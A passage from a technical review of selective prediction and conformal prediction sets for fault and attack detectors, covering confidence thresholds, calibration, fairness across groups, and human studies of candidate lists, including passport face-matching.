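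*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) shows that AUGRC always ranks two gates on the same model in the same order as AUROC, the probability that a right label scores higher than a wrong one. AUGRC therefore can't serve as an independent check on AUROC's ranking. Some recent studies, such as *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), report both areas. Comparing areas between papers is riskier. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that AURC changes with how researchers normalize it and whether they pool results from separate test runs.

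For someone installing one gate on one detector, the error at the intended answer rate is probably more useful than the area. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes how a policy can have a better area because of its results at answer rates of 50–70% and still be worse at 80%. *ShiftGuard* reports the error at answer rates of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% alongside the area.

### What the gate can measure

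So far the gate has looked only at the top probability. It could also use the gap between the top two, or the spread over all classes. The usual measure of spread is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, divided by the logarithm of the number of classes so that it runs from 0 (all the probability on one class) to 1 (equal probabilities). These rules can disagree completely about the same pair of events:

| | Event A | Event B |
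|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.60 / 0.38 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Top probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gap between the top two | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Spread (normalized entropy) | 0.68 | 0.86 |

A gate on the top probability treats events A and B alike. A gate that requires a gap of at least 0.30 shows the label for B and withholds it for A, while a gate that allows a spread of at most 0.75 does the opposite.

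If the probabilities are calibrated and all errors cost the same, the top probability is the right score to use under Chow's rule, since the labels for events A and B are each right 60% of the time. The other scores can still help when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. They can also help decide what to do after withholding a label. Event A has practically two candidates, which makes a short list useful, while B has three. With only two classes, all three scores put the cases in the same order, so the choice of score makes no difference.

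The experiments don't show that one score is always best. *One Score, Two Decisions* compared the top score with the gap. In one test, which involved matching terms in text to database entries, the gap did better over the whole curve, but the top score did better by 8.2 points at the chosen operating point. The study treats that difference as unresolved. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the top probability with a score that runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. The two performed almost identically on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, the top probability gave 10% error at an answer rate of 60%, while the other score gave more than 20%.

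Averaging several separately trained networks looks more promising. In tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that averaging five networks closed more of the gap to a perfect ordering than the other methods they tried. This requires training and running five models.

### Setting the threshold on held-out cases

The simplest way to set a confidence threshold for a target error rate is to take labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on, sort them by confidence, and choose the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate meets the target. This tends to underestimate the error rate on new cases, because the held-out cases are only a sample and the search favours thresholds whose error rate happens to be low on that sample.

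Geifman and El-Yaniv add a safety margin. For a given threshold, they count the *n* held-out labels that the gate would show and the *e* errors among them. They then find the error rate *b* at which so few errors would occur with probability of only δ:

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *e*) C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = δ

The true error rate is below *b* with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the method tries several thresholds, it divides δ by the number of tries. A binary search keeps this number small (13 for 5,000 cases).

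The margin between the observed error and *b* can be large. Suppose 650 held-out labels pass a gate at 0.8 and 58 of them are wrong, an observed error of 8.9%. With δ = 0.05 and a single threshold, *b* is about 11%. A designer who has promised an error of at most 10% therefore needs a stricter gate or more labelled cases. Even 300 displayed labels with no errors only support a promise of at most 1% error.

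On CIFAR-10, the method kept the error rate below the chosen target. The network got about 6.5% of labels wrong when it labelled every image. With a target of 1% and δ = 0.001, it labelled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those labels wrong. With a target of 5%, it labelled 96.0% with an error of 4.86%. Geifman and El-Yaniv also applied the method to five-label lists on ImageNet, where they could guarantee that at most 2% of the displayed lists would omit the true class while showing a list for almost 60% of images.

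The guarantee covers the average over displayed labels, so one class can have a far higher error rate than the rest. It also requires the held-out and future cases to be independent draws from the same source. The tank recordings would badly violate this requirement because their neighbouring readings are nearly identical. The guarantee also no longer holds when the inputs change. Checking the error on fresh data takes little effort by comparison. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies such gates to identifying molecules, verifies on separate cases that the error stays below each target.

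### When the stated probabilities are wrong

Setting the gate at 1 − *r* relies on the probabilities being accurate. Suppose that in the example the 250 labels at 0.85 are right only 70% of the time. A gate at 0.8 still shows them, so 20 + 75 = 95 of the 650 displayed labels are wrong, an error rate of 14.6% instead of 8.8%. With *r* = 0.2, the average loss for those 250 labels is 0.3 each when they are shown, but would be only 0.2 if they were all withheld.

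Expected calibration error, the standard summary of miscalibration, can make this look harmless. It sorts cases into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. In this example it is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. A designer who saw an error below 4% might not expect two thirds more errors on the screen.

A threshold set from held-out errors is more robust because it depends only on the order of the scores. If labels scored at 0.85 are wrong too often, the search sets the threshold above 0.85.

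Several methods repair the probabilities after training, also using held-out cases:

- **Temperature scaling** divides the raw scores by one constant before rescaling them to probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident.
- **Isotonic regression** fits a rising step function from stated confidence to observed accuracy.
- **Histogram binning** gives all the cases in a confidence bin the same probability, the bin's observed accuracy.
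- **Vector and Dirichlet scaling** adjust the raw scores separately for each class.

A calibration method that preserves the order of the cases makes 1 − *r* a meaningful threshold but can't change the curve of error against answer rate. Rabanser and Papernot stress this because people often expect calibration to improve a gate's ranking. Temperature scaling can change the order when there are more than two classes. Events A and B above both have a top probability of 0.60, but a constant of 2 lowers A's to 0.51 and B's to 0.46, so A now ranks above B. In Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 tests, though, temperature scaling improved calibration and left the gap to a perfect ordering largely unchanged. They advise against histogram binning for gates because it creates ties that the gate can only break at random. They also advise against vector and Dirichlet scaling, which earlier work found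 to worsen the ranking.

Average calibration can also hide opposite errors in different classes. Suppose half of the 250 labels at 0.85 are "spoofing" and are right 95% of the time, while the other half are "failed sensor" and are right 75% of the time. Together they are right 85% of the time, which matches the stated confidence. With *r* = 0.2, the system should show the spoofing labels and withhold the others, but a single threshold can't separate them because they all have the same stated confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes the general case that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class can do better.

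### Class-specific thresholds in an intrusion detector

*Deciding When Not to Decide* (Al-Masri, 2025) uses class-specific thresholds in classifying attacks on internet-connected devices. Its system, NeutroSENSE, averages three classifiers' probabilities for normal traffic and seven attack types. It then splits each prediction into "truth", "falsity" and "indeterminacy", terms from neutrosophy, a branch of logic. The gate is controlled by the indeterminacy score, which is the normalized entropy from the table above.

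The score helps separate right labels from wrong ones. It averaged 0.24 for right predictions and 0.62 for wrong ones. When every label was reported, accuracy was 97.3%. When labels scoring above 0.4 were withheld, with the same threshold for all classes, accuracy on the remaining labels rose to more than 99.8%.

That gate flagged over 12,000 predictions. Al-Masri reports that a "substantial fraction" of them were wrong but gives no figure. Most were probably right, because if half had been wrong, the test set would have contained over 6,000 errors. At an error rate of 2.7%, that would require more than 220,000 test cases, and the paper's table lists about 267,000 cases in the whole original dataset.

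The class-specific thresholds are less convincing. Each is the 80th percentile of the indeterminacy scores within its class, so the system flags about 20% of every class, however accurate it is on that class. Labels for man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder secretly relays traffic between two devices, were right about 99% of the time. Even if every error were flagged, only about 5% of the flagged labels in that class would be wrong. "Normal" labels were right 92% of the time, so up to about 40% of the flagged ones could be wrong. A threshold based on each class's error rate or the consequences of its errors would flag "normal" labels for review much more often than man-in-the-middle labels.

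The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the labels that remain under the class-specific gate, so readers can't tell whether it beats the single gate. It also computes the thresholds on the test set, which leaves no fresh data to check them on. The test set comes from data that included computer-generated examples of the rarer classes, so its mix of traffic differs from the original, and some test cases may closely resemble training cases. Al-Masri acknowledges making no comparison with other scores, such as entropy or the gap between the top two probabilities, although the indeterminacy score is itself entropy. No human reviewers took part, so the study can't show whether flagging helps people reach the right answer.

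Another problem is that the paper balances accuracy against answer rate by multiplying the two and looking for the highest product. This product is the share of all cases shown with a correct label, so withholding labels can never increase it. In the thousand-case example, it falls from 80.75% to 73.25%, 59.25% and 38% as the confidence threshold rises. As expected, the product in the paper peaks where the system withholds almost no labels.

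### Gates that help some groups more than others

Withholding low-confidence labels can improve average accuracy while doing little for the cases the model handles worst. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five collections of photos, X-rays and text, each with a misleading cue. For example, a model that classifies hair colour in celebrity photos can rely on gender, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men.

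In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the misleading cue was negation words. Lowering the answer rate from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On the celebrity photos, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier withheld more labels. Results for the worst group were mixed on the other three datasets, even though average accuracy rose on all five.

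Withholding the least confident labels can lower accuracy for a group if the model is right less often when it is confident than when it is unsure. Suppose a group has 100 cases. The model is unsure about 50, of which it gets 25 right, and confident about the other 50, of which it gets 20 right. Accuracy is 45% if the operator sees every label and 40% if the operator sees only the confident ones. Jones and colleagues proved more generally that, for a broad family of symmetric, roughly bell-shaped confidence distributions, raising the confidence threshold steadily improves a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily worsens it if it starts below.

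They also calculated the results for a hypothetical gate that showed the same numbers of right and wrong labels but chose them without regard to group. The real gates did worse than this for the worst group, so showing fewer labels doesn't fully explain the widening gap.

The same thing could plausibly happen in a fault detector. If an attack closely imitates a common fault, the model may label it as that fault with high confidence. A confidence threshold would then let the operator see the wrong label while hiding correct labels that had lower confidence. Jones and colleagues didn't test fault detectors, but a designer can check for this problem by plotting a separate curve for each fault type, machine and site.

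The remedy they tested trains the model to reduce its loss on whichever group is currently doing worst, instead of changing the confidence threshold. Accuracy became more even across groups when the model labeled every case, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for the worst group too, although small gaps remained on two of the datasets. The method requires knowing each training case's group, which is easy when the groups are machines or sites but much harder when they depend on a misleading cue that nobody has noticed.

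*FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that withholding predictions lowers the error rate but doesn't by itself reduce the imbalance in outcomes between demographic groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that existing disparities widen because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, which means those groups also lose more of their labels.

Some newer methods balance withholding across groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that researchers usually check this balance only for broad groups, which can leave small subgroups badly served. It proposes deciding uncertain cases in a small subgroup so that they are consistent with the larger group around it, and withholding a label only when the evidence rules out every fixed prediction. Relying on the larger group could be the wrong choice for a rare attack that looks like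 a common fault.

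## Lists whose length follows the model's uncertainty

A strict gate can hide useful information. If a detector assigns 0.48 to a failed sensor, 0.47 to spoofing and almost nothing to other causes, the gate shows no label, although the operator could have started with two good candidates. A variable-length list shows one label when the model is confident and more when it isn't.

### How long the list should be

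Ha (1997), in *The optimum class-selective rejection rule*, looked for the best trade-off between how often a list omits the true class and how many classes it contains on average. Say an omission costs 1 and each class on the list costs *t*. Adding a class with probability *p* lowers the expected cost of an omission by *p* and raises the reading cost by *t*. The list should therefore contain the most probable class and every other class for which

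*p* > *t*

If checking a candidate takes 2 minutes and leaving out the true cause wastes 20 minutes, *t* is 0.1. The variable list in the first table of this report uses this cut-off. When *t* is above 0.5, the list always has one label, because two classes can't both have a probability over 0.5. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, treat Chow's rule for withholding labels as the special case in which a list contains either one class or all of them.

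Ha's rule can give odd-looking lists. With *t* = 0.2 and probabilities of 0.24, 0.21, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18, it shows two classes and drops a third that is almost as likely as the second. Le Capitaine and Frélicot describe an alternative by Horiuchi that ends the list at the first large gap between successive probabilities. These probabilities have no large gap, so the list would contain all five classes. Ha's rule still has the lower expected loss if the losses are as stated. It also did better than heuristic rules in character-recognition experiments with a neural network, reported in Ha's *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR* (1997).

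To use the rule, a designer needs a value for *t* and well-calibrated probabilities. Conformal prediction requires neither. The designer picks a containment rate and uses held-out cases to set the cut-off.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier:

1. Choose the target containment rate, 1 − α. For 90%, α is 0.1.
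2. Collect *n* labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on.
3. Score how badly the model's output fits the true class in each case. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the true class.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off, *q*.
5. For a new event, list every class whose score is at most *q*. With the simple score, that means every class with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

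Suppose a five-class detector for the tank rig has 19 held-out cases, with these scores:

0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.40, 0.48, 0.57, 0.70, 0.85, 0.96

For a 90% target, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th score is 0.85, so the list includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15.

| | Normal | Failed sensor | Spoofing | Wrong connection | Plastic bag | Length of list |
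|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.05 | **0.91** | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Event 2 | 0.04 | **0.55** | **0.38** | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Event 3 | 0.05 | **0.30** | **0.22** | **0.18** | **0.25** | 4 |

The classes in bold go on the list. With this score, the result is practically Ha's rule with *t* = 0.15, except that *t* comes from the held-out cases rather than from the costs.

If the new event comes from the same source as the held-out cases, its true-class score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the other 19. It falls in the first 18 places 90% of the time, and the true class is then on the list. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces longer lists. Like the error guarantee for a gate, this guarantee can fail if new events come from a different source than the held-out cases.

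With too few held-out cases, the list must include every class. For example, with eight cases and a 90% target, step 4 uses the ninth score, which doesn't exist. A low target can produce empty lists. At 70%, the cut-off in the example would be the 14th score, 0.40, so a class would need a probability of at least 0.60 to be listed. Event 2 would then get no labels, even though it has two obvious candidates.

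The experiments described below used a more elaborate score, called RAPS. A class's score is the sum of the probabilities of all the classes ranked above it, plus a random fraction of its own probability. To keep lists short, RAPS also adds a penalty for classes far down the ranking.

### An average, not a promise about the list on screen

The 90% is an average over future events and over possible sets of held-out cases. Suppose that out of 1,000 events, a detector gives 700 a one-label list, 200 a two-label list and 100 a four-label list, and that these lists contain the true class in 665, 170 and 65 cases respectively. The total is 900, which matches the 90% target, but an operator looking at a four-label list still faces a 35% chance that all four labels are wrong.

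Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes wrongly call such lists "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee the containment rate for each individual event without making assumptions about the data, but a designer can check the rate for each list length. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did this for 25,000 ordinary photos with a 95% target. They found rates between 94.6% and 97.8%, so the average was a fair description of every length they checked.

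The long-run containment rate also depends on which cases happen to be in the held-out sample. With 19 held-out cases and a 90% target, its standard deviation across samples is about 6.5 percentage points. With 999 cases, it is just under one point.

A display can easily misstate how often a list contains the answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) includes a display that reads "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by three labels. The 92% is an average over lists of all lengths, so the figure for that particular list could be higher or lower. "Lists like these contain the answer 92% of the time" would still be wrong if "like these" means three-label lists. A more accurate display would give the measured rate for lists of the length shown.

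### Variable lists against lists of three

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomized trial to test whether variable lists help people more than fixed ones. Participants named everyday objects in photos taken from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or decided what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 always saw three labels, and 50 saw a variable list. Each of the 450 participants did 20 practice trials and then 50 real ones, or 100 in the photo task.

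To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the three-label list omitted the right answer on held-out cases, then built the variable-length lists to omit it equally often. The effect size in the last column is the difference in average accuracy between the two groups given lists, divided by the typical spread in accuracy among people.

| Task | Classes | Model's first label right | Three labels contain the answer | Variable list contains the answer | Average length of variable list | Advantage of variable list (effect size) |
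|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

People with variable lists were more accurate on all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. On the emotions task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people with three labels, even though the variable lists contained the answer slightly less often.

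Most of the benefit seems to come from one-label lists. When the researchers repeated the emotions task with a less efficient method, the average list length rose from 2.49 to 2.77 and accuracy fell to 56.9%. Accuracy at any given length was about the same, but there were fewer one-label lists. A better model also helped people with variable lists much more than people with fixed ones, because it produced more one-label lists.

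A variable list is shorter, and its length shows how uncertain the model is. The trial can't separate the effects of these two advantages. The lists also differed in whether they revealed the model's best guess. People with a one-label list knew it, while people with three labels didn't, because the screens didn't show the model's ranking or probabilities. A ranked list of three would have been a stronger comparison, and so would a single label, which the trial didn't include.

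Variable lists didn't consistently save time. They were clearly faster for names, but on the emotions task people without any help were fastest. Reading and comparing candidates takes effort. In *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (Lu, Qu and Gurevych, 2026), six people who used software to draft review comments found several candidates helpful but also reported some extra mental load.

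#### When the model alone did better

On the emotions and names tasks, the model's first label was right more often than any group of people, including those with lists. By the break-even calculation from the tank study, to match the first label on the emotions task, people choosing from the variable list needed to pick correctly in 67.2 / 91.8 = 73% of the cases where the list contained the answer. They did so in at most 59.1 / 91.8 = 64%.

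On the photos, all three groups beat the model, possibly because the photo model was the only one of the three that hadn't trained on examples from the dataset it was tested on. The emotion and name models had learned how their datasets' annotators label things, which an outsider can only guess. Whether an operator resembles the people in the photo task or those in the other two probably depends on whether the operator has evidence or knowledge that the model lacks.

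### Variable lists against one label and ten

Zhang and colleagues got less favourable results with a much harder task. They recruited 600 people to label 16 photos each, choosing from 1,000 classes. Participants saw no prediction, one label with its probability, ten ranked labels with their probabilities, or a list of varying length ranked by confidence but without probabilities. They could also search the whole set of classes, and they earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

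Overall accuracy was 0.41 without predictions, 0.63 with one label, 0.64 with ten and 0.66 with a variable-length list. Seeing any prediction made a far larger difference than which kind people saw. Results differed greatly between photos, though. Twelve of each person's 16 photos had heavy artificial damage, such as blur, snow or frost. Half of the photos were easy for the model and half were hard, and within each half the researchers balanced photos with shorter and longer variable-length lists.

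The table gives the estimated accuracy for four kinds of photo.

| Photos | Average length of variable list | One label | Ten labels | Variable list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged, hard, shorter lists | 8.0 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Damaged, easy | 5 and 28.1 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Damaged, hard, shorter lists | 30.1 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Damaged, hard, longer lists | 90.8 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

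On the easy damaged photos, all three displays always contained the right answer. People still missed it about 10% of the time with one label and about 20% of the time with a variable-length list, where any extra labels were wrong answers they could choose.

The order reverses on the hard damaged photos. For those with the longest lists, the single label was right for one photo in ten and the ten labels contained the answer for two in ten, while the variable list contained it for nine in ten. But people without any prediction got 52.2% of these photos right, about the same as with the variable list. The variable list therefore helped little here, but it was still better than the ten labels, which lowered people's accuracy by 22 points. The variable list was useful on the hard damaged photos with shorter lists, where people working alone got only 23.6% right.

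The researchers classed photos as easy or hard by the probability that the model gave the true class, with the dividing line at about 0.49. The first label is therefore almost certain to be right on an easy photo and is often wrong on a hard one. An operator doesn't know which kind of event is on the screen. The overall figures also depend on the mix of easy and hard photos, so one label might well have done better than the variable list in a system where most events are easy for the model.

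#### Why the two studies disagree

List length is probably the main reason. With 10 or 20 classes, Cresswell and colleagues' variable lists averaged about two labels, which people can read quickly. Zhang and colleagues had 1,000 classes, and their lists averaged about 34 labels across the mix of photos each person saw, so people had to search them. Even so, on hard, undamaged photos, where Zhang and colleagues' lists averaged eight labels, the variable list had the highest estimated accuracy, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

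The studies also used different displays for comparison. Cresswell and colleagues compared their variable-length lists with three unranked labels shown without probabilities. Zhang and colleagues compared theirs with displays that included probabilities, which they suggest helped people find the right label on easy photos.

The choice of photos matters too. Cresswell and colleagues drew test cases at random, apart from balancing the classes, so many were easy and got a one-label list. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many photos with long lists. Of their 25,000 undamaged photos, 56% had a list of at most one label, but the undamaged photos in the experiment had lists averaging 20 labels.

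The tank detector, with 15 classes, is closer to the first study in list length, so variable lists are promising for it, provided that most have only one or two labels. Neither experiment tested a policy of showing either one or two labels, so there's no direct evidence on whether a full conformal list would work better than that simpler policy.

### Forbidding answers outside the list

In both experiments, people could choose a label that wasn't on the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) compared a system that let people choose only from a list of varying length with one that let them choose freely from 16 labels. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, people were more accurate with the restriction when the model was well calibrated.

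Requiring operators to choose from the list can make them more accurate, even though it only removes options, because people sometimes reject a list that contains the right answer. Suppose the lists contain the true cause in 950 of 1,000 events, and an operator goes outside the list 60 times. In 20 of these cases, the list omits the true cause and the operator finds it. In the other 40, the true cause is on the list and the operator rejects it. Forbidding outside answers turns the 20 right answers into wrong ones, so it improves accuracy only if the operator would get more than 20 of the other 40 right when forced to use the list.

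The possible gain from banning answers outside the list is limited by how often people give them. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people with lists of varying length chose an answer outside the list about 5% of the time for objects, 8% for emotions and 1% for names. A ban would have changed only those answers, unless it also changed how people approached the task.

The 20 lost answers differ from the errors the restriction prevents, because the operator would have got them right alone and the system made that impossible. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez-Rodriguez studied this problem in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024). A designer who judges a system only by average accuracy could overlook many such errors, as long as the system prevents slightly more of the other kind.

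For fault and attack detection, a strict ban on answers outside the list seems a bad idea, because an operator who recognized a new kind of attack would have no way to report it. A "none of these" option would fix this, but operators would sometimes wrongly reject the list, which the ban was meant to prevent.

### Lists that help some groups more than others

The object-naming trial gave an early sign that lists don't help equally with every object. The model was poor at recognizing bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people given its lists tended to do worse on these objects than people without help.

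Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, followed this up with 600 new participants. They had to name the occupation of a person in a photo, name the occupation described in a short biography, or identify the emotion in a voice recording. The groups were four age categories for the photos and two genders for the biographies and recordings. Some participants had no help. The others had one of three kinds of variable list:

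- an ordinary conformal list, with one cut-off for everyone and a 90% target
- a conformal list with a separate cut-off for each group, so that every group gets a containment rate of about 90%
- a list with a cut-off chosen for its average length, which also contained the answer about 90% of the time.

Many researchers regard the separate cut-offs as the fair option, because they stop the lists from omitting the right answer more often for one group than for another. In this study, the separate cut-offs gave the least even results across groups of the three options on two tasks, and practically tied for least even on the third.

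The study uses odds ratios to measure how much the lists helped. An odds ratio of 1.34 means the list multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.34. Someone who gets 70% right alone would get 76% right with that list, or 68% with a list whose odds ratio was 0.91. With ordinary lists, the odds ratio for photos was 1.34 for younger people and 1.08 for older people. With separate cut-offs, it was 1.37 for younger people and 0.91 for older people. The table shows the ratio between the odds ratios of the most-helped and least-helped groups, where 1 means equal help.

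| Task | Ordinary conformal list | Separate cut-off for each group | List set by average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| Voice recordings | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

Equal containment has this effect because the only way to raise containment for a group that is hard for the model to label is to make that group's lists longer. In the photo task, separate cut-offs reduced the largest gap in containment between groups from 11.4 points to 2.6, but increased the largest gap in average length from 0.75 labels to 3.16. People find the right answer less often in long lists, so the lists were less useful for the group that was already harder to label.

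Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend giving all groups lists of similar length, or one-label lists equally often, but their own results don't fully support this. On the biographies, the lists set by average length differed in length by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet they produced the most uneven help of the three methods, at 1.34. Either something besides length matters or the measurements are noisy.

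Some of these differences could be noise. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photos showed older people, and the 0.91 for that group isn't statistically distinguishable from 1, so the study doesn't establish that the lists harmed them. The ratio of the most-helped to the least-helped group is also above 1 whenever the estimates differ, even if the real effects are equal. The more convincing evidence is that separate cut-offs helped the groups less evenly than ordinary lists did on all three tasks.

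In a detection system, the groups might be machines, sites or types of event. If a designer gives an old, noisy machine its own cut-off to reach 90% containment, its operator may get lists of five causes, while the operator of a new machine nearly always sees one. Equal containment therefore doesn't mean that both operators get equal help. The separate cut-off could still be worth using if leaving an attack off the list is dangerous enough.

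### What to do with a list

The obvious best use of a calibrated probability is to work out the expected loss of each action and take the action with the lowest. Hullman and colleagues argue that a prediction set has no such best use for someone who wants to keep average losses low, even when that person has no information beyond the model's.

Operators can use different reasonable strategies to interpret the same list and reach different conclusions. Suppose that half of all past events at a plant were failed sensors, a third were wrong connections and a sixth were spoofing, and the screen shows "wrong connection; spoofing" with a stated containment rate of 95%. One operator divides the 95% in proportion to the past rates, giving 63% for a wrong connection and 32% for spoofing. Another treats everything on the list as equally likely and puts both at 50%. Neither uses the right figure, which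 is how often each cause has turned out to be true when this exact list appeared. An operator is unlikely to know that, since 15 classes allow 32,767 possible lists.

Hullman and colleagues also raise the more basic problem that lists can help only operators who partly understand how readings relate to causes. An operator who knew this relationship exactly would learn nothing from the list, and one who knew nothing about it would be poorly qualified to make the final decision. How a list helps the operators in between depends on what they already know.

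Participants' own reports are consistent with this. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 39% of participants with variable lists said they looked at the predictions first and then judged them, while about 23% said they formed their own idea first and then checked whether it was on the list.

The answer is better defined for cautious decision makers. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved that prediction sets are the right form of information for someone who wants the best result they can count on with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They also proved that this person should choose the action whose worst outcome is the least bad, as in the earlier tank example.

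Here is how that works for a list of "failed sensor; spoofing", with invented losses:

| Action | Loss if failed sensor | Loss if spoofing | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the sensor | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Isolate the network | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Stop the pump and read the level by hand | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The cautious operator stops the pump, because the loss then can't exceed 5 as long as the true cause is on the list. An operator who wants the lowest average loss needs the probabilities as well as the list. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, stopping the pump is best, with an expected loss of 4.45 against 9.55 for replacing the sensor. If they are 0.85 and 0.15, replacing the sensor is best, with an expected loss of 3.85 against 4.15 for stopping the pump. The 0.15 cut-off from the earlier example would produce the same list in both cases.

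So the proof doesn't refute Hullman and colleagues' point. They cite the proof and accept that caution may be reasonable in settings such as medical treatment, but note that it may not suit every use. At a plant where "spoofing" appears on many lists with a low probability, the cautious rule could stop the pump several times a day. Showing the probabilities next to the labels would let the operator choose either approach, if the probabilities are calibrated.

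Kiyani and colleagues' result also assumes that the outcome is fixed before anyone acts. That is true of a diagnosis, since replacing a sensor doesn't change what caused the alarm, but not of what happens next, since isolating the network may stop an attack that would otherwise have continued. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) extends the theory to such cases by building a separate list of possible outcomes for each action. The operator picks the action whose worst listed outcome is least bad, and the containment rate applies to the outcome of that action. The method gave better results than existing ones in simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment, but an algorithm, not an operator, chose the actions in those tests.

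## How people search a ranked list of candidates

Most of the lists in the last section named familiar things, such as objects or emotions. Passport officers and fingerprint examiners search harder lists. The software fills these with strangers' faces or prints that resemble the one in question, and often none is a match.

### Four possible outcomes

Face recognition software compares each passport applicant's photo with those of existing passport holders to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. It scores each existing photo for similarity and shows an officer the few with the highest scores. The officer either picks the photo that shows the same person or answers "none of these".

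| | Officer picks someone | Officer answers "none of these" |
|---|---|---|
| The match is on the list | Correct pick, or wrong pick | Miss |
| The match isn't on the list | Wrong pick | Correct rejection |

A miss here is the officer's mistake, because the match was on the list. If the software leaves out a match that is in the database, answering "none of these" counts as a correct rejection, even though the fraud goes undetected.

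### How often passport staff get it right

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of eight real Australian passport photos. The software chose the eight faces closest to an applicant's photo from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photo of the applicant. These earlier photos were on average six to ten years old. The researchers showed the eight photos in random order.

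In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They were right on 45.1% of lists for adult applicants, 41.1% for teenagers and young adults, and 39.0% for children. Choosing at random among the nine possible answers would have scored 11%, so the students clearly got some useful information from the faces. But they would have scored higher, 50%, by answering "none of these" every time.

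The second experiment included 24 passport officers who check such lists as part of their job. They averaged eight years of service, yet got 48.1% right, compared with 47.6% for 48 untrained people. Officers with longer service were no more accurate. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in detail when a colleague suspects fraud, got 69.1% right. Everyone had 18 seconds per list. The limit probably mattered little, since the students in the first experiment had no time limit and took only about ten seconds.

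The examiners did better because they made fewer wrong picks. When the match was on the list, they missed it as often as the others did, but they chose the wrong face about 20 percentage points less often. White and colleagues suggest that feedback and working alongside other specialists may have helped, though the examiners may simply have had more natural ability. There were only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is also uncertain.

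In a benchmark of the time, the same software put the right person among its top eight in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million police photos. White and colleagues conclude that such scores should be halved to estimate the accuracy of software and operator together. That is a reasonable warning but a rough calculation. The 90% covers only searches where a match exists, while the officers' 48% also includes correct rejections. The share of matches the whole system finds is

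containment rate × share of correct picks when the match is on the list

If the containment rate is 90%, an officer who picks correctly from half of the lists that contain the match finds 45% of all matches, and one who picks correctly from 70% of them finds 63%. The experiment doesn't measure exactly how often officers pick correctly from such lists, because the researchers added the earlier photo whether or not the software would have found it. Some of those photos may have been unusually hard to recognize.

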